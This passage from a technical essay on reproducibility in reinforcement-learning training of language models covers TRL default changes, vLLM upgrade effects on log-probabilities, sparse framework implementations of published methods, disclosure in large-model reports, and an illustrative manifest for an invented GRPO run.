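These changes arrived at different times. Hugging Face's April 2025 documentation had already dropped the division by response length, and Pan dates the switch to token averaging as the default to August. The mismatch correction followed on 3 September, when TRL merged the code proposed by LeonEricsson (2025), in *[GRPO] Truncated Importance Sampling to address rollout-training mismatch*. Two papers written a few months apart could therefore both report default settings but have trained with different losses.

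In the earlier example with responses of 10, 100 and 300 tokens, the change in averaging alone raises the wrong responses' share of the weight from 50% to 95%. If the second paper proposes a new method and compares its score with the first paper's, the difference also includes the effects of changes in averaging, KL penalty, temperature and mismatch correction. The same can happen within one project if the developers upgrade TRL after running the baseline.

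The KL default matters most for RLHF. Hugging Face justifies the default coefficient of 0 with studies that trained on verifiable rewards, but the same trainer also accepts a learned reward model. A developer who uses a learned reward model and keeps the defaults trains without the penalty that discourages the policy from exploiting that model's errors. TRL also doesn't load the reference model when the coefficient is 0, so it can't log how far the policy drifts from it.

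Defaults are also a poor guide to the settings a published run used. Hugging Face's example for following DeepSeek-R1 limits responses to 32,768 tokens, 128 times the default, and uses 16 responses per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.001.

### Most methods have no shared implementation

Pan screened papers from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 1,598 that proposed a general method for training language models with reinforcement learning. By October 2026, only 37 of these methods (2.3%) had been added to any of the seven frameworks. Methods from 2026 had less time to be added, but the share was only 4% even for those from 2025. For the other methods, a researcher needs the original code or has to rebuild it. In Pan's sample of 2025 papers, which was not limited to methods missing from the frameworks, 44% linked to training code in their first version.

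A framework option named after a paper is weak evidence that the code reproduces the paper's results. Pan counted 70 additions of the 13 recent methods that at least three frameworks include. The methods' own authors wrote the code for only six of these additions, while other named people wrote it for 40. The rest came from accounts that Pan couldn't identify or from methods without an author list. Pan also read the discussions of 88 merged code changes that added recent methods. Only 26 showed training results, and 41 still had an unresolved concern when the maintainers merged them.

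Code can also change soon after its release. NVIDIA removed the first GSPO implementation from its NeMo-RL framework after one day and restored it four days later with fixes to the tests. A record should give the exact commit, because "NeMo-RL with GSPO" doesn't identify which version ran.

### Upgrading the generation software

The record of a run should include the version of the generation software. *vLLM V0 to V1*, a 2026 post from ServiceNow, describes how upgrading vLLM changed the training curves of ServiceNow's PipelineRL library. The post reports that the new engine by default returned log-probabilities computed before temperature scaling and truncation, while PipelineRL expected log-probabilities computed after those steps.

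In the earlier two-token example, sampled at temperature 0.7, the ratios would start at 1.07 and 0.46 instead of 1 if the training code applied the temperature correctly but used the engine's values as the denominator. In PipelineRL, changing one setting removed the average offset in the log-probabilities but left a gap in the training curves, so that setting's default was only part of the problem.

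The report in the forum thread *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2* is harder to interpret than others. A user found that rewards rose less well after a vLLM upgrade. One suggested cause was the point at which the new version computed log-probabilities. The user tried computing them just after temperature scaling instead and got a similarly poor reward curve, which counts against this explanation.

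Masters and colleagues cite an OpenRLHF issue in which reward curves diverged between vLLM 0.8.1 and 0.8.3 with the same seed. Their brief mention gives neither the curves nor the number of runs, so it is a reason to investigate the upgrade rather than evidence that it caused the divergence.

Two runs of the same software version can diverge even when they share a seed. verl's *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training* describes a single-turn mode in which generation can repeat bit for bit. Conversations with tools can't be repeated this exactly, because tool calls take varying amounts of time, which changes the order in which requests reach the generation engine. A developer who suspects that an upgrade changed the results should first run the old version twice with the same seed to see how much they vary without the upgrade.

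A lack of complaints doesn't show that a version is safe either. Pan found 48 reports of training failures among 7,075 issues and discussions opened in the seven frameworks since January 2025. Of these reports, 23 described a collapse or divergence without naming a cause. Pan searched opening posts by keyword, so these are minimum counts, but they suggest that users seldom report such failures publicly.

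### What reports on large models disclose

Pan also read the technical reports of 13 open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters, looking for the 13 widely included methods. Six reports say the developers used at least one of them. Of these methods, token averaging appears most often, in three reports. Separately, four reports say the developers removed the KL term. OpenAI's report on gpt-oss gives no such detail.

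Some reports describe a variant of a known method under another name. LongCat-Flash-Thinking uses a form of dynamic sampling, but it samples prompts with replacement, while DAPO samples them without replacement. A few reports include failed attempts, which can save other developers work. For example, MiniMax tried Clip-Higher for its M1 model and didn't keep it.

Only four reports name one of the seven public frameworks. Seven name an in-house system, MiniMax-M1's names none, and Llama-Nemotron's names an older NVIDIA library. When the training code is private, outsiders can't look up what the report omits. Developers may also have used a method that their report doesn't mention. Pan searched only for these 13 methods, so the review doesn't show how often reports disclose other details, such as chat templates or the scores given to unfinished responses.

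### Keeping the responses behind a score

Masters and colleagues propose publishing a "rollout card" with each result. The card contains the task, the model's outputs and tool calls, the environment's responses, timing, and any failures. It also includes the rule used to turn these records into a score and a list of what that rule left out. The proposal concerns agents, but the same information is useful for RLHF.

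An audit of 50 popular training and evaluation repositories found none that reported the number of failed, errored or skipped rollouts alongside the main score. It also lists 37 cases in which programs score, count or time comparable work differently. The evidence varies in strength, since only five of these cases apply two rules to exactly the same output and most of the others compare separate runs or conventions.

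Failures during training can change the advantages of successful responses. In Prime Intellect's *verifiers* library, a reward function that raises an error produces a reward of 0, which is included in the group's average. TRL marks a missing reward as "not a number" but skips it when summing the rewards, so it affects the total the same way a 0 would.

Suppose three of four responses receive rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and the reward call for the fourth fails. If the program counts the failure as 0, each correct response has an advantage of 1.00 under GRPO. If it drops the fourth response before computing advantages, that advantage is 0.71. Someone who sees only the average reward in the log can't tell a failed reward call from a bad response.

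Stored responses also let researchers answer questions that the original study didn't address. Without rerunning any model, Masters and colleagues found from the published records of a safety benchmark that 1,002 of 4,855 responses with safe text also included forbidden tool calls.

### A record for one run

Verma's 2026 guide links every reported number to a manifest, a file that describes the run that produced the number. The record below shows what a manifest could contain for an invented GRPO run with a learned reward model. Readers can recover entries marked "Code" from the released program, configuration and launch command, while entries marked "Log" are lost unless the developers save them during or after the run.

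| Field | Entry | Recoverable from |
|---|---|---|
| Software and hardware | trainer commit, generation engine and library versions, eight GPUs of one type | code if the release pins versions; log for hardware |
| Models | exact revisions of the starting policy, reference model and reward model | code if it pins revisions |
| Prompts | 51,200 prompts, cut at a paragraph break if longer than 512 tokens | code and data |
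| Tokens and masks | saved chat template, padding on the left, separate padding and EOS IDs, loss includes EOS | code and tokenizer files |
| Reward | read at the EOS token; human-written responses average 0, standard deviation 1.6 | code for the position; log for the statistics |
| Unfinished responses | limit of 1,024 tokens, 1 subtracted from the score, kept in the loss; share falls from 6% to 1% | code for the rule; log for the share |
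| Failed reward calls | removed before the group mean; 112 of 409,600 responses | code for the rule; log for the count |
| Sampling | temperature 1.0, no top-p or top-k, dropout off | code if set explicitly; log for the settings in force |
| Old log-probabilities | recomputed by the trainer; correction weights capped at 2 | code for the rule; log for the mismatch |
| Advantages | eight responses per prompt; group mean subtracted, then divided by the batch's standard deviation | code |
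| KL penalty | coefficient 0.02, in the loss, estimated as $u-\log u-1$; final KL of 12 nats | code for the rule; log for the KL |
| Loss | token averaging over the whole minibatch on all GPUs; clip range of 0.2 | code |
| Batches | 512 responses, two minibatches, microbatches of four, one pass | code |
| Optimizer | PyTorch's Adam, epsilon $10^{-8}$; learning rate falls linearly from $10^{-6}$ to zero over 1,600 steps | code for the plan; log for interruptions |
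| Number format | BF16 for training and generation | code |
| Seeds | three, with the prompt IDs of each first batch | log |
| Search | nine pilot settings and all their results | log |
| Evaluation | final checkpoint, temperature 0, 500 prompts, judge model's version, average response lengths | code for the settings; log for the judgments |

A PPO run also needs entries for the value model's starting weights, $\lambda$, value clipping, and any whitening of rewards or advantages.

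The "code" entries are reliable only if the release includes the exact commit and the command that started the run. A configuration file often lists only the settings that the developer changed, so the program should also save the default values it used for the rest.

Saving the responses takes little space. This run produces 409,600 of them, and if they average 400 tokens, storing each token's ID and its log-probability from both programs takes about 2 gigabytes at four bytes per value. Saving the scores and masks too lets another researcher recompute the advantages under a different rule or look for unfinished responses.
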